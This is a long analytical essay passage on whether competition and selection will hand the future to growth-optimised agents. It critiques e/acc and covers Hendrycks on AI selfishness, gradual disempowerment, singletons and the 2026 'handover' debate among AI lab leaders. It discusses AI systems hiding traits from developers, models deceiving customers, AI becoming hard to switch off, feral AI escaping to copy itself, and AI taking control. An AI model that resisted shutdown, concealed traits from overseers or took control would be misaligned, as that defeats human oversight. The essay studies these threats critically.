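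Hanson expects the fastest settlers to leave behind large regions with plenty of unused resources and very few inhabitants. In two cases he analyses, colonists should launch no seeds until growth at home has slowed. So even if selection for speed determines who settles the frontier, it doesn't follow that a civilisation should rush to reach it.

The result also depends on how far settlers travel in each flight. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. If craft could cross much greater distances in a single flight, few generations would separate the founders from the furthest colonies, and the founders' values would have less time to change. Hanson (2008) adds in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants behave depends on how strongly they coordinate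 during a crucial era.

### Consciousness and leisure as expenses

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how selection might affect minds. He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers, where they can edit and duplicate themselves. They might hand over some of their mental work to specialised programs that do it better. If conscious thought turns out to be an inefficient way to do anything useful, people who keep handing over work will outcompete those who don't. The result could be an advanced and complex economy with no conscious beings left to enjoy what it produces.

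In Bostrom's other scenario, the winners are conscious but only work. He suggests that humans may have evolved humour, dancing and art partly as demanding displays, which helped them win mates and allies because they were hard to fake. If software minds could prove their abilities with less effort by letting others inspect them, the displays would use up resources without bringing any benefit. Lineages that gave them up would grow faster.

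Bostrom offers these as possibilities not to be dismissed, and each depends on whether the thing lost was useful. Verdon guesses the opposite in his forecast about "zombies". Neither man has evidence about whether conscious minds would need fewer resources than unconscious ones, because nobody yet knows how to tell them apart.

Land makes the most sweeping claim. In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, he argues that an intelligence that uses its abilities to become more intelligent will outcompete one with any other goal. He is attacking the view that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. If he is right, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips or help people must lose to one whose only goal is to become more intelligent.

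Land's conclusion only follows if having other goals slows a system's growth while it is competing. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with poetry could spend its first thousand years improving itself, because that would let it write far more poems later. Until it started writing, it would grow as fast as Land's ideal competitor. His argument works much better against systems that divert resources to their other goals early or can't stick to a long plan. It therefore supports the claim that impatient systems will lose more than the claim that all goals other than self-improvement will disappear.

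### Competition without offspring

Firms don't have children, and they often copy a successful rival before it can replace them. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how they can still end up sacrificing what they value. In a multipolar trap, many competitors want the same thing, and one of them finds that giving up something else improves its chances. The rest must do the same or fail. Once they all have, the advantage is gone, and they have all lost what they gave up.

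In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz quotes one of Alexander's examples. Coffee plantations discover a pesticide that increases their yield but makes their customers sick. The customers don't know, and the government hasn't regulated it yet. Normally a plantation has to satisfy its customers to sell to them, but the pesticide lets it sell more while harming them. An owner who refuses to use the pesticide has higher costs than everyone else and may go out of business.

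Some replies to Alexander question how often anyone is in this position. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* claims that he seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win if people were just 95 percent selfish. That may be right about a single trap, because one owner with a conscience could tell the customers about the pesticide. It is less convincing over many generations, because selection also acts on the other 5 percent, and generous lineages lose share unless generosity helps their growth at least as much as it hurts it.

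A forum post called *Moloch* distinguishes contests that a competitor can win with one trait from contests that require several. A plantation that competes only on price can give up everything else, but one that also needs healthy workers, a good reputation and a licence can give up much less. Real firms mostly need several traits to compete, which helps explain why centuries of commerce haven't destroyed everything people care about.

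### Will selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks argues that these pressures will soon act on AI systems. He imagines one firm telling its AI agents never to break the law, and a less scrupulous firm telling its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second firm's agents have more options and will generally earn more, so other firms copy them. Even if some developers build agents that care about people, he expects others to outcompete them with agents that don't.

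Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose a company uses two AI programs, one that is easy to switch off and another so tightly connected to daily work that turning it off would cause chaos. When the managers want to save money, they will switch off the easy one. Programs that are hard to remove therefore become more common, although no one set out to build them that way. Because developers can copy and change software quickly, Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could pass in minutes.

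His historical evidence is the change in how researchers build AI. Engineers could read the rules inside Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Modern systems learn for themselves and can do much more, but even their developers don't fully understand them. Companies accepted this because better performance helped sales. That is decent evidence that competition can erode safety. It doesn't show that AI systems acquire traits that help them spread against their developers' wishes, because developers chose these systems for their usefulness.

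A more recent paper, published in October 2025 by Batu El and James Zou, comes a little closer. The blog Language Log drew attention to it in *"Moloch's bargain"?*. The paper is about the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. An audience can reward an advertisement that it doesn't know is false, so a developer who trains a model to win customers may also train it to mislead them. As in Alexander's coffee example, the customers lack the information to choose well.

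In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks has confused two very different kinds of selection. They point out that Lewontin's conditions hold for both wild animals and pets. In the wild, animals that look after themselves usually leave more offspring. But breeders kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient. Showing that AI meets the conditions therefore doesn't show that it will become selfish, because that depends on who is selecting and what they want.

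They add that AI development also differs from textbook evolution in other ways. Engineers make large, planned changes instead of waiting for small, accidental ones, and they borrow ideas from competing systems, so lineages mix. In their view, spaniels have floppy ears because people found them cute, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of selfish genes.

Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average value into two parts. One comes from some variants spreading faster than others, and the other from differences between each version and the next. Deceptive models might sell better, which would make deception more common, but developers who noticed this could retrain the next version to be honest. Deception could then become rarer even if all of Hendrycks's conditions hold. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can detect and remove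 bad traits faster than market competition spreads them.

Hendrycks makes the good counterargument that a clever system might understand what its developers are looking for and hide the traits they would remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. To count as evolution, they say, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without the developers successfully countering it. The charge of circularity is fair but offers limited comfort, because if training produced some selfishness by accident, selection for good behaviour in tests might preserve the systems that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe, but they would not attribute it to natural selection.

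They also don't claim that a domesticated AI must be safe. People breed fighting dogs, and an army might breed AI to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went "feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). An escape like the one that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 wouldn't be enough to start this kind of evolution. Escaped systems would also have to make copies that differed from one another and lasted long enough to make more.

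The domestication argument has weakened in one respect since Boudry and Friederich made it. They could point out then that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so AI already does much of the work of making its successors, although people still decide which models to train and release. If people gave up those decisions too, Boudry and Friederich would expect the AI systems to plan their own development, which wouldn't be blind selection. But the systems might plan it to serve their own goals, and humans would have lost control whether or not the selection was blind.

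### Firms and states that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Its argument starts from the fact that economies and governments have always needed people. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of national income and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies try to please customers because customers have money, which most of them earn by working.

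If AI can do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, this link breaks. A company that has people check its decisions will be slower than a competitor that lets AI decide. Training a human expert also takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Once young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist these pressures to eventually lose out to those who don't.

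They expect something similar to happen to states. A government funded by income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative, but one funded by taxes from AI companies has much less reason to care what citizens want. Those companies can also use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect the jobs they have left.

The growth calculation applies here with one important difference: companies can copy each other. If a bank sees that a rival saves money by using AI, it can close the gap by doing the same the following year, but then both banks rely on AI. This helps the slower bank keep up, but it doesn't help the people the bank used to employ. Through copying, relying on AI can displace other ways of running a bank much faster than one company could outgrow all the others.

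Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish losing share from getting poorer. In relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. Relative disempowerment could become absolute when growth reaches physical limits.

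The weakest step is the forecast that human oversight will be a serious handicap, which won't hold equally everywhere. Oversight is worth the expense where mistakes are very costly, or where customers and courts insist that a person take responsibility. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, where companies have also competed over dangerous technology. An airline gains little by skipping safety checks if passengers and regulators will punish it after a crash. But a slow loss of influence over a company or a government is harder to see than a crash, and the people who lose influence may not be the company's customers.

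*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment take for granted that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because developers need enormous investment and the consent of governments. If millions of people lost their wages, they would buy less and might vote for politicians who promised to shut down data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people's ability to react shrinks as the process goes on, and that AI could make it harder for them to organise. It therefore matters a great deal when the harm becomes obvious. People can strike, vote and withhold taxes if they notice it while companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, but they will have little left to bargain with if they notice it only afterwards.

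## What could stop growth from deciding the future?

The selection argument depends on three conditions: lineages compete openly, they keep their habits, and both last long enough for small differences in growth to add up. Anyone who wants a different future can try to prevent one of these conditions.

The problem is easier if AI takes everyone's job but works loyally for human owners, because the owners can still decide what the wealth is for. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for the hardest version. He supposes that developers have solved alignment and nobody needs human labour, then asks whether good values would still have inherent disadvantages against "locusts", which want growth and power for their own sake.

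### Grow first, spend later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2012 blog post, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading", that good values would put a spacefaring civilisation at very little disadvantage. A civilisation that wants happy people around every star can send out the same fast craft as one that only wants to spread, claim the stars, and fill them with happy people later. Waiting would waste very little of the stars' energy. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a civilisation that put off using its light for ten million years would lose 0.2 percent of it.

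A civilisation with other goals can keep up with those that only want to expand for as long as it is willing to postpone those goals, just as an AI that wants to write poetry can improve itself first.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines a more general version in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, because an extra mark is never a disadvantage. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

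Christiano imagines that an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans can be treated as 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, none of the 100 players has an advantage, and each should end up with 1 percent of the future on average. Humans would then keep 99 percent between them, however ambitious the AI was. Their share must be flexible influence, meaning resources they can later use for any purpose.

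### When copying fails

Copying protects values about how resources are eventually used, but it does much less to protect values about how to get them. A lineage that refuses to break its promises, or to run its factories on suffering minds, may grow more slowly at every step. If these scruples reduce its growth rate by two percentage points, it is in the same position as the slow lineage, which lost its majority after 230 years.

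Human oversight can be one of these ongoing disadvantages, because people who insist on approving each decision fall behind a rival AI that plans in seconds. If they give up that approval, they rely entirely on their AI being aligned.

Some goals are also easier to give to an AI. A developer can check whether a system made money or gained territory, but can't easily check whether it will make people's lives better over the next century. Owners with simple goals might therefore get more effective agents and cooperate more easily with one another.

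Threats cause a different problem. Christiano's symmetry argument works when one player's loss is always another's gain, but that condition fails if the players can destroy what they are competing for. Suppose a kind lineage and a ruthless one have equal power, and the kind one moves first. Either can start a war that gives the attacker a 70 percent chance of taking everything and a 30 percent chance of ruining everything for both. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of taking control.

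The ruthless lineage cares only about winning, so it prefers war. The kind lineage thinks a universe run by its rival would be 80 percent as good as its own, because someone would still be there to enjoy it. If the kind lineage values its own victory at 100, attacking is worth 70, waiting to be attacked is worth 56 (70 percent of 80), and surrendering is worth 80. It therefore surrenders, even though it has the same weapon and the first move. If it thought the rival's universe was only half as good as its own, it would do best to start the war itself.

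A patient lineage also has to keep its original goals while it grows. If its heirs come to value growth for its own sake over a million years, they will end up with the locusts' values without being defeated. This would be especially likely for Hanson's settlers, whose values change from colony to colony.

### Growth at the speed of light

Exponential growth can't last long by astronomical standards. Suppose the two lineages from the selection argument, one growing at 10 percent a year and the other at 8, together start with humanity's present energy use of about 19 trillion watts, and their energy use rises in line with their wealth. After about 110 years, they would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the fast lineage would own 9 percent of their combined wealth. After about 350 years, they would need the Sun's whole output, and the fast lineage would own 92 percent. A physical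 limit that freezes everyone's share therefore helps slow growers only if it comes early enough.

After that, getting more energy means travelling to other stars, and nothing travels faster than light. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at a steady speed v occupies, after t years, a sphere with this volume:

volume = (4/3)π(vt)³

The sphere's volume grows at a yearly rate of 3 ÷ t, where t is the number of years it has been expanding. That is 3 percent a year after a century but only 0.3 percent after a thousand years. The rate doesn't depend on speed, so civilisations that start expanding at the same time grow by the same percentage each year. If one expands at 99 percent of the speed of light and another at 98 percent, the slower one's sphere stays about 3 percent smaller by volume.

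This comparison gives each civilisation its own sphere, but if both start from Earth, they would compete for the same stars. The faster civilisation's craft would reach a star 100 light years away about a year earlier, and a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years earlier. If the first to arrive can keep the other out, the faster civilisation might get nearly everything. If the slower one left ten years earlier, it would stay ahead for only about 970 light years.

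Still, the light-speed limit makes copying easier. Accelerating a craft to 0.99 of light speed takes about 50% more energy than accelerating it to 0.98, and a civilisation that already uses the output of a star can easily supply that for small craft. A locust can't keep pulling ahead by caring more about speed, because there is almost no extra speed to gain. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for settling distant galaxies than for the first few centuries after people build advanced AI, when growth could still be exponential and a small lead could compound.

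### Keeping what you have

Slow growers could also survive by being very hard to rob. If seizing a star takes far more resources than the star would provide, its owners can give up on growth, spend their time on music and still keep the star.

Distance may help defenders, because an attacker has to bring its equipment across light years while they can use a whole star. But an attacker can send craft at nearly the speed of light. If one left from 100 light years away at 99% of light speed, the defenders would see the launch only about a year before it arrived. Nobody knows which side would have the advantage.

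Even a large advantage for defenders may not last. Suppose an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win. A rival that starts out equal and grows two percentage points faster each year reaches that ratio in about 115 years. But if both are expanding spheres, the ratio between them stays the same and the rival never reaches it. Strong defence therefore only delays a faster-growing attacker's win while growth is exponential, but it could protect slow growers permanently once growth stops being exponential.

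On Earth, property rights could do the same with far fewer resources. A family that owns its land outright can't lose it to a higher bidder unless it sells. But someone has to enforce property rights, and governments that no longer depend on their citizens for taxes might not bother.

Defence also protects every owner, including a colony that tortures its inhabitants. And it doesn't determine who gets the unowned stars, so there could still be a race for those.

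### Ending the competition

In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy for the bleak scenarios he described would be a coordinated global policy that changes which kinds of mind succeed. This would require a singleton, a world order in which one decision-making body can settle the most important questions and enforce its decisions. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, or a set of global rules with effective means of enforcement.

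A singleton could remove selection with a tax. If it takes 2 percent of the fast lineage's wealth each year and spends the money on things that don't help anyone grow, both lineages grow at 8 percent and their shares stop changing. A single country that tried this would probably drive its fastest growers abroad, so the tax has to cover everyone. A singleton could also divide up unclaimed space before anyone sets off, which would remove most of the reason to race.

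Its authority would have to last and reach distant colonies, though. An order to a colony 10,000 light years away takes 10,000 years to arrive, and no human institution has lasted that long. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that AI could solve this problem. Human regimes change because rulers die, successors want different things and guards switch sides. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its systems, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. It could also store simulated minds of its founders and consult them about cases that the original rules didn't foresee. "AGI and Lock-in" concludes that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

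A simple calculation about backups shows why they think so. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its values in different places, each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost in any century, and the institution replaces lost copies from the surviving ones. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10^20. Over a million years, the risk is about one in 10^16.

These invented numbers depend on the copies failing independently. Backups don't help if the founders wrote down the wrong thing, because every copy contains the same mistake. The larger argument also requires AI that reliably does what the founders want, and an institution too strong for any rival to overthrow.

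A singleton that could stop growth from deciding the future could do so just as well for a tyrant, and well-meaning founders could do terrible harm too. If the great powers of 1800 had been able to fix their values forever, slavery might never have ended. A singleton could try to avoid this by locking in very little, such as a ban on conquest and a fair way to change the other rules, but its founders would still have to decide what counts as fair.

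How much power a singleton needs depends on how well the other escapes work. If patient people can copy the locusts and defenders usually win, an agreement to divide up empty space and punish attacks might be enough, and people could otherwise live as they liked. In Carlsmith's hardest case, by contrast, good values are a competitive disadvantage at every step. If attack is also easy, even a small group of locusts could threaten everyone, and stopping them might take constant surveillance of the whole population by a government with the kind of power that critics of singletons fear.

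Nobody knows yet which case is closer to the truth. But this uncertainty undermines the claim that growth-optimised systems will dominate the future whatever anyone wants. That claim is true only if all these escapes fail, and at least two of them, copying and coordination, depend partly on what people want and how soon they act.

### Handing decisions to AI

One possible singleton is a superintelligent AI that people deliberately put in charge. By late 2026, people in the AI industry were openly arguing about this idea, which they called "handover". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, discusses an essay in which Scott Alexander sets out several versions. The one he seems to favour would ask a fully aligned superintelligence to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, or when most of humanity would have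 consented. She also quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who dislikes the idea but sees no other option once superintelligence exists.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this fatalism is widespread. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying in October that people in the industry accept such a future because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", even if they don't think it is good. He published a written version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, as his own view and not the company's. The reason he gives there is close to gradual disempowerment: competition rewards owners who let AI run their companies.

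Ball urges people to resist. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, in The Harvard Salient, replies that Ball's remedies include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, which could create a government-run monopoly. This is the same objection made to singletons, applied to a single country.

In early November, Altman said that people should not give superintelligence control of the future, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he also rejected a future in which humans do whatever tasks AI systems think worthy of reward. Amodei had raised a very similar possibility in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

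On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to unnamed sources, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

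Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions, and said that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency. He also distinguished governing from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating such jobs is often good, though he would limit how far AI may build its own successors.

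The distinction answers much of the Axios story, since people can let an AI drive and still vote on the traffic laws. It fits the 2024 essay less well, because an AI economy that distributes resources according to what the systems think people should be rewarded for comes fairly close to governing. Amodei offered this only as one possibility, though, and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he could find was the slide, which he dates to 2023.

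Ball argues that competition will push people to give up control even if they hate the idea, so Amodei's dislike of handover, however sincere, doesn't refute the argument. To refute it, someone would have to explain what would stop that pressure.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. OpenAI warned that even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control.

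*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls this proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a threshold that stops a company until it passes a test can slow it down even if the threshold later moves. But the proposal is very incomplete. Language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone can't show how far ahead of people a system is in the ways that matter for control. And if a company stops at a threshold while its rivals continue, the pause only makes that company the slower lineage.

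Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has suggested another way to keep people in charge. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would monitor their AI systems closely and use the aligned ones to keep any misaligned ones too far behind to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

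NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant people lost control of what happens to them, and that the company thinks every leading laboratory should be prepared to promise the same.

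## If growth wins, is that a reason to help it?

Suppose that copying, defence and coordination all fail, and growth-optimised systems do end up owning the future. E/acc concludes that people should help them get there sooner. Verdon, writing as beff, never sets the reasoning out in order, but it comes to something like this:

1. The universe favours matter that captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
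2. Systems that grow, copy themselves and become more intelligent do this best, so the future will belong to them.
3. This tendency is the "will of the universe".
4. People should follow the will of the universe.
5. So people should speed up the arrival of such systems, including advanced AI.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims. The physics gives them little support, but someone could accept both and still ask what follows. Step 3 only renames the tendency. Step 4 moves from fact to value by introducing "should", and this move doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

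The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality moved from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. "This mushroom is poisonous" doesn't logically imply "you shouldn't eat it" unless you add that you ought to stay alive. People usually leave that premise unstated because hardly anyone disagrees with it, but plenty of people disagree with step 4. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post about England's theory, names this unexplained move from "is" to "ought" as the main philosophical criticism of e/acc.

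Verdon does try to fill the gap. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview he gave soon after *Forbes* named him, he describes the adaptation that produced life and civilisation and says "that process is good and we should keep it going", which he calls e/acc's core thesis. Put that way, the argument has no logical error, but it rests on a value that needs defending. He defends it by saying that people have a responsibility to extend the process because it brought them here. That is a weak reason, since someone whose grandparents met because of a war can be glad to exist without wanting more wars.

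He also can't mean that people should assist every natural tendency. Bodies decay and infections spread, and doctors work against both. A defender of e/acc would say that its concern is life and intelligence, which plagues threaten. That is a sensible reply, but it separates good natural tendencies from bad ones, and the universe's "will" can't be the basis for that distinction because it includes both.

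### Do surviving values have to favour growth?

Verdon answered the is–ought objection more directly in a Twitter thread. He admitted that he was deliberately treating two meanings of "ought", what is probable and what is right, as one, but argued that the two converge. In his account, people judge what is right by their values, which come from their culture, and cultures compete. Values that help their holders grow will spread, and the rest will die out. He calls this memetic fitness, after "memes", ideas that pass from person to person much as genes pass from parent to child.

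This may correctly predict what people will believe, but it doesn't show whether they will be correct. Suppose a sect believes the Sun is solid gold. Its couples each raise four children, who all keep the faith, while couples outside the sect raise two. The sect would double every generation while everyone else's numbers stayed level. Starting from one person in a thousand, it would have a majority after ten generations, but its belief would still be false because the Sun is mostly hydrogen.

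Verdon could answer that morality has no equivalent of the Sun's chemistry, so "right" can only mean whatever values are left at the end. But then a regime could make itself right by killing everyone who disagreed with it. And if no values are truer than any others, people alive now have no reason to defer to the values of whoever wins later.

*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* recounts an argument between Verdon and Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate. In the post's paraphrase, Leahy says he values puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon replies that evolution hard-coded the liking for friendship, and Leahy accuses him of confusing "is" with "ought". The post sides with Verdon, and on a narrow reading it's right, since explaining where a value came from isn't a moral claim. The explanation becomes a moral claim only if it is meant to show that Leahy should care about growth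 instead.

But the example weakens Verdon's case. If friendship spread because it helped people survive, then competition has already produced a value that people hold for its own sake and that isn't about growth. To survive selection, a value has to cause growth, or at least not hinder it much, but the people who hold it don't have to admire growth. Parents who love their children may raise more of them than parents who want to maximise their number of descendants, and a firm whose engineers love elegant machines may outgrow one whose engineers love market share. So even if memetic selection is as powerful as Verdon thinks, the winners may not believe in e/acc.

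### Is resistance futile?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon says thermodynamics is like gravity in that people have to obey it whether or not they believe in it. He also says he doesn't think slowing down is an option.

If growth-optimised systems are certain to take over whatever anyone does, a protester who tries to stop them achieves nothing, and neither does an engineer who works nights to help them. If the chance is instead 90 percent without help and 95 percent with it, helping makes a difference, but so does persuading the helpers to stop. Whether anyone should help then depends on whether the takeover would be good, which is the question the appeal to futility was meant to avoid.

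An accelerationist might say that the outcome is certain but its date is not. Effort could then bring the date forward, but resistance could also push it back, so the accelerationist can no longer claim that resistance is pointless. Nor does this show which date is better. Someone can think an event is inevitable, and even desirable, and still want to postpone it, as Verdon does with death. He tells Fridman that people, companies and empires must all die at some point, and that this is good because it makes room for new ones. He then says that people should probably live longer, since a more complicated world takes longer to learn about.

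Verdon isn't much of a fatalist. He says the future isn't on "stiff rails" and that his principle is only a statistical statement. He worries that pessimism about technology can be self-fulfilling, and he wants to spread optimism for the same reason. He says he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it, and that e/acc pushes for speed because the balance had tipped too far towards constraint. These are judgements about what American technology needed in 2023, and a reasonable person might judge differently in 2026.

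Verdon sums up a more practical version of the argument as "grow or die". Anyone who refuses to join the race will lose influence over the future, so even people who hate the race should take part. This is a real reason to act, but only while rivals keep racing, and it supports keeping up with them more than making everyone go faster. Whether anyone can restrain the race is a separate question. Verdon describes the alternative to acceleration as letting go of technology and going back to the forest, which leaves out people who want more technology at a slower pace.

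He also makes the point using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. He says growth-optimised systems are likelier to exist in the future, so people should accelerate to maximise their mutual information with that future. The idea seems to be that we should want the future to carry some trace of us. That's an attractive aim, but it fits badly with the rest of e/acc. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to love music or sport. If it keeps its taste, an observer in the far future can work out which it loved, and the mutual information is one bit. If competition turns it into the same growth-optimised machine either way, the observer can't tell, and the mutual information is zero.

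Verdon is right that survival matters, since dying out would leave no trace of us either. But the more completely selection determines what survivors are like, the less they will inherit from us in particular. Someone who wanted to maximise mutual information with the future would rather preserve today's values than let competition revise them.

### Is more consciousness good in itself?

Verdon has a better argument than any of these, and it doesn't depend on the universe having a purpose. He thinks that consciousness is precious and that people have a duty to spread it. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a forum post about the movement, complained that the post showed little curiosity about what Verdon actually thinks, and pointed to the lines in his notes about carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. Many people who dislike e/acc could share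 this value. If more consciousness is better, and growth produces more consciousness, then there is a reason to favour growth. Hume's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because one of its premises is a value.

The weak point is now the claim that growth produces what Verdon values. He measures civilisation's progress by energy, partly because he thinks nobody can cheat on it. He criticises effective altruists for counting units of pleasure, which he thinks could lead people to feel good all day while their society decays. He has a point about pleasure, but energy is easy to waste. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. Its first level equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 174,000 trillion watts. A civilisation that used that much power to run nearly nine million billion human brains, at roughly 20 watts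 each, would rank the same as one that used it to heat an empty desert.

Energy use might still be a decent measure of what a civilisation can do, but it doesn't measure how the civilisation uses that ability or whether anyone benefits.

Even a count of conscious minds would leave out how well their lives go. A prison planet full of tortured minds contains a great deal of consciousness, but Verdon presumably wants minds whose lives go well. He also says that accelerationists owe it to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support, which assumes that creating extra happy people is good and not just permissible. Philosophers disagree about that. Whichever view is right, he needs growth to lead to good lives, and systems that compete to grow will produce good lives only if those lives help growth or barely slow it down.

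### Would conscious minds win?

Verdon answers the worry that the winners will feel nothing by forecasting that "zombies" will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". In his notes, he also describes consciousness as a phase transition, like water turning to ice, that intelligence reaches with enough scale and optimisation.

The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if every sufficiently intelligent system becomes conscious, there are no brilliant zombies for conscious systems to outcompete. The most charitable reading is probably that zombies will lose because they are less intelligent, and that anything intelligent enough to beat them will be conscious. This reading depends on the phase transition, which the notes assume without argument.

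Selection acts on what systems do and what they cost to run, so consciousness gives a system an advantage only if it improves one of these. Suppose two accounting programs produce identical work, but only one is conscious. If having experiences adds 2 percent to that program's power bill and nothing to its output, firms will buy the other. Verdon gets the result he wants if consciousness improves the work by more than it costs, or if no program can do the work without being conscious.

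Human beings are some evidence for Verdon's side. Evolution gave us consciousness along with our intelligence, which suggests that consciousness either did something useful or was a by-product of abilities that did. But evolution was working with neurons, and engineers working with chips may get the same results more efficiently without consciousness, just as they built aircraft that fly faster than any bird without flapping. Verdon can't easily dismiss this possibility, because he tells Fridman that human intelligence is a single point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and he objects to the term "artificial general intelligence" because it puts humans at the centre. If he's right, the fact that human minds are conscious is little evidence that the others would be.

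So Bostrom's scenario of a rich economy with nobody left to experience it remains possible. Competition would not correct the mistake, because such an economy could keep growing and climbing the Kardashev scale.

### Worthy heirs and consent

Some people would welcome AI successors even if humans disappeared. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, holds a version of this view. Its supporters think AI systems could be worthy heirs, roughly as children are to their parents, and that it would be petty to hold them back because they aren't made of flesh.

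Verdon's notes contain two arguments that would support this view. He compares insisting on the human form to believing that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and he says that if earlier species had feared evolutionary offshoots, humans would never have existed. The comparison with astronomy is weak because geocentrism was a false belief about where the Earth is. People can accept that they aren't the cleverest beings possible without concluding that their lives matter less. The point about earlier species is true, but any victor could make it, including a species of intelligent wasps that had wiped us out.

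Defenders of worthy succession need to say what makes an heir worthy and show that the systems likely to take over will qualify. If worthiness requires consciousness, kindness or curiosity, they need some reason to think these systems will have it. Winning the competition is evidence of worthiness only if the same traits produce both. Parents usually have some influence over what their children become, so if selection alone decides what our successors are like, comparing them to our children is mostly misleading. If developers can shape them, it matters a lot whether developers have time to do it well.

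They must also explain why the heirs should replace people instead of living alongside them. Asked whether he worries that AI will replace humans, Verdon says that people will most likely augment themselves with it, while other AI systems develop without any tie to biology. But he also says that the world will converge on whatever arrangement grows fastest. If augmented humans grew more slowly than machines alone, his forecast of coexistence would fail, and his commitment to maximal growth would give him no reason to object.

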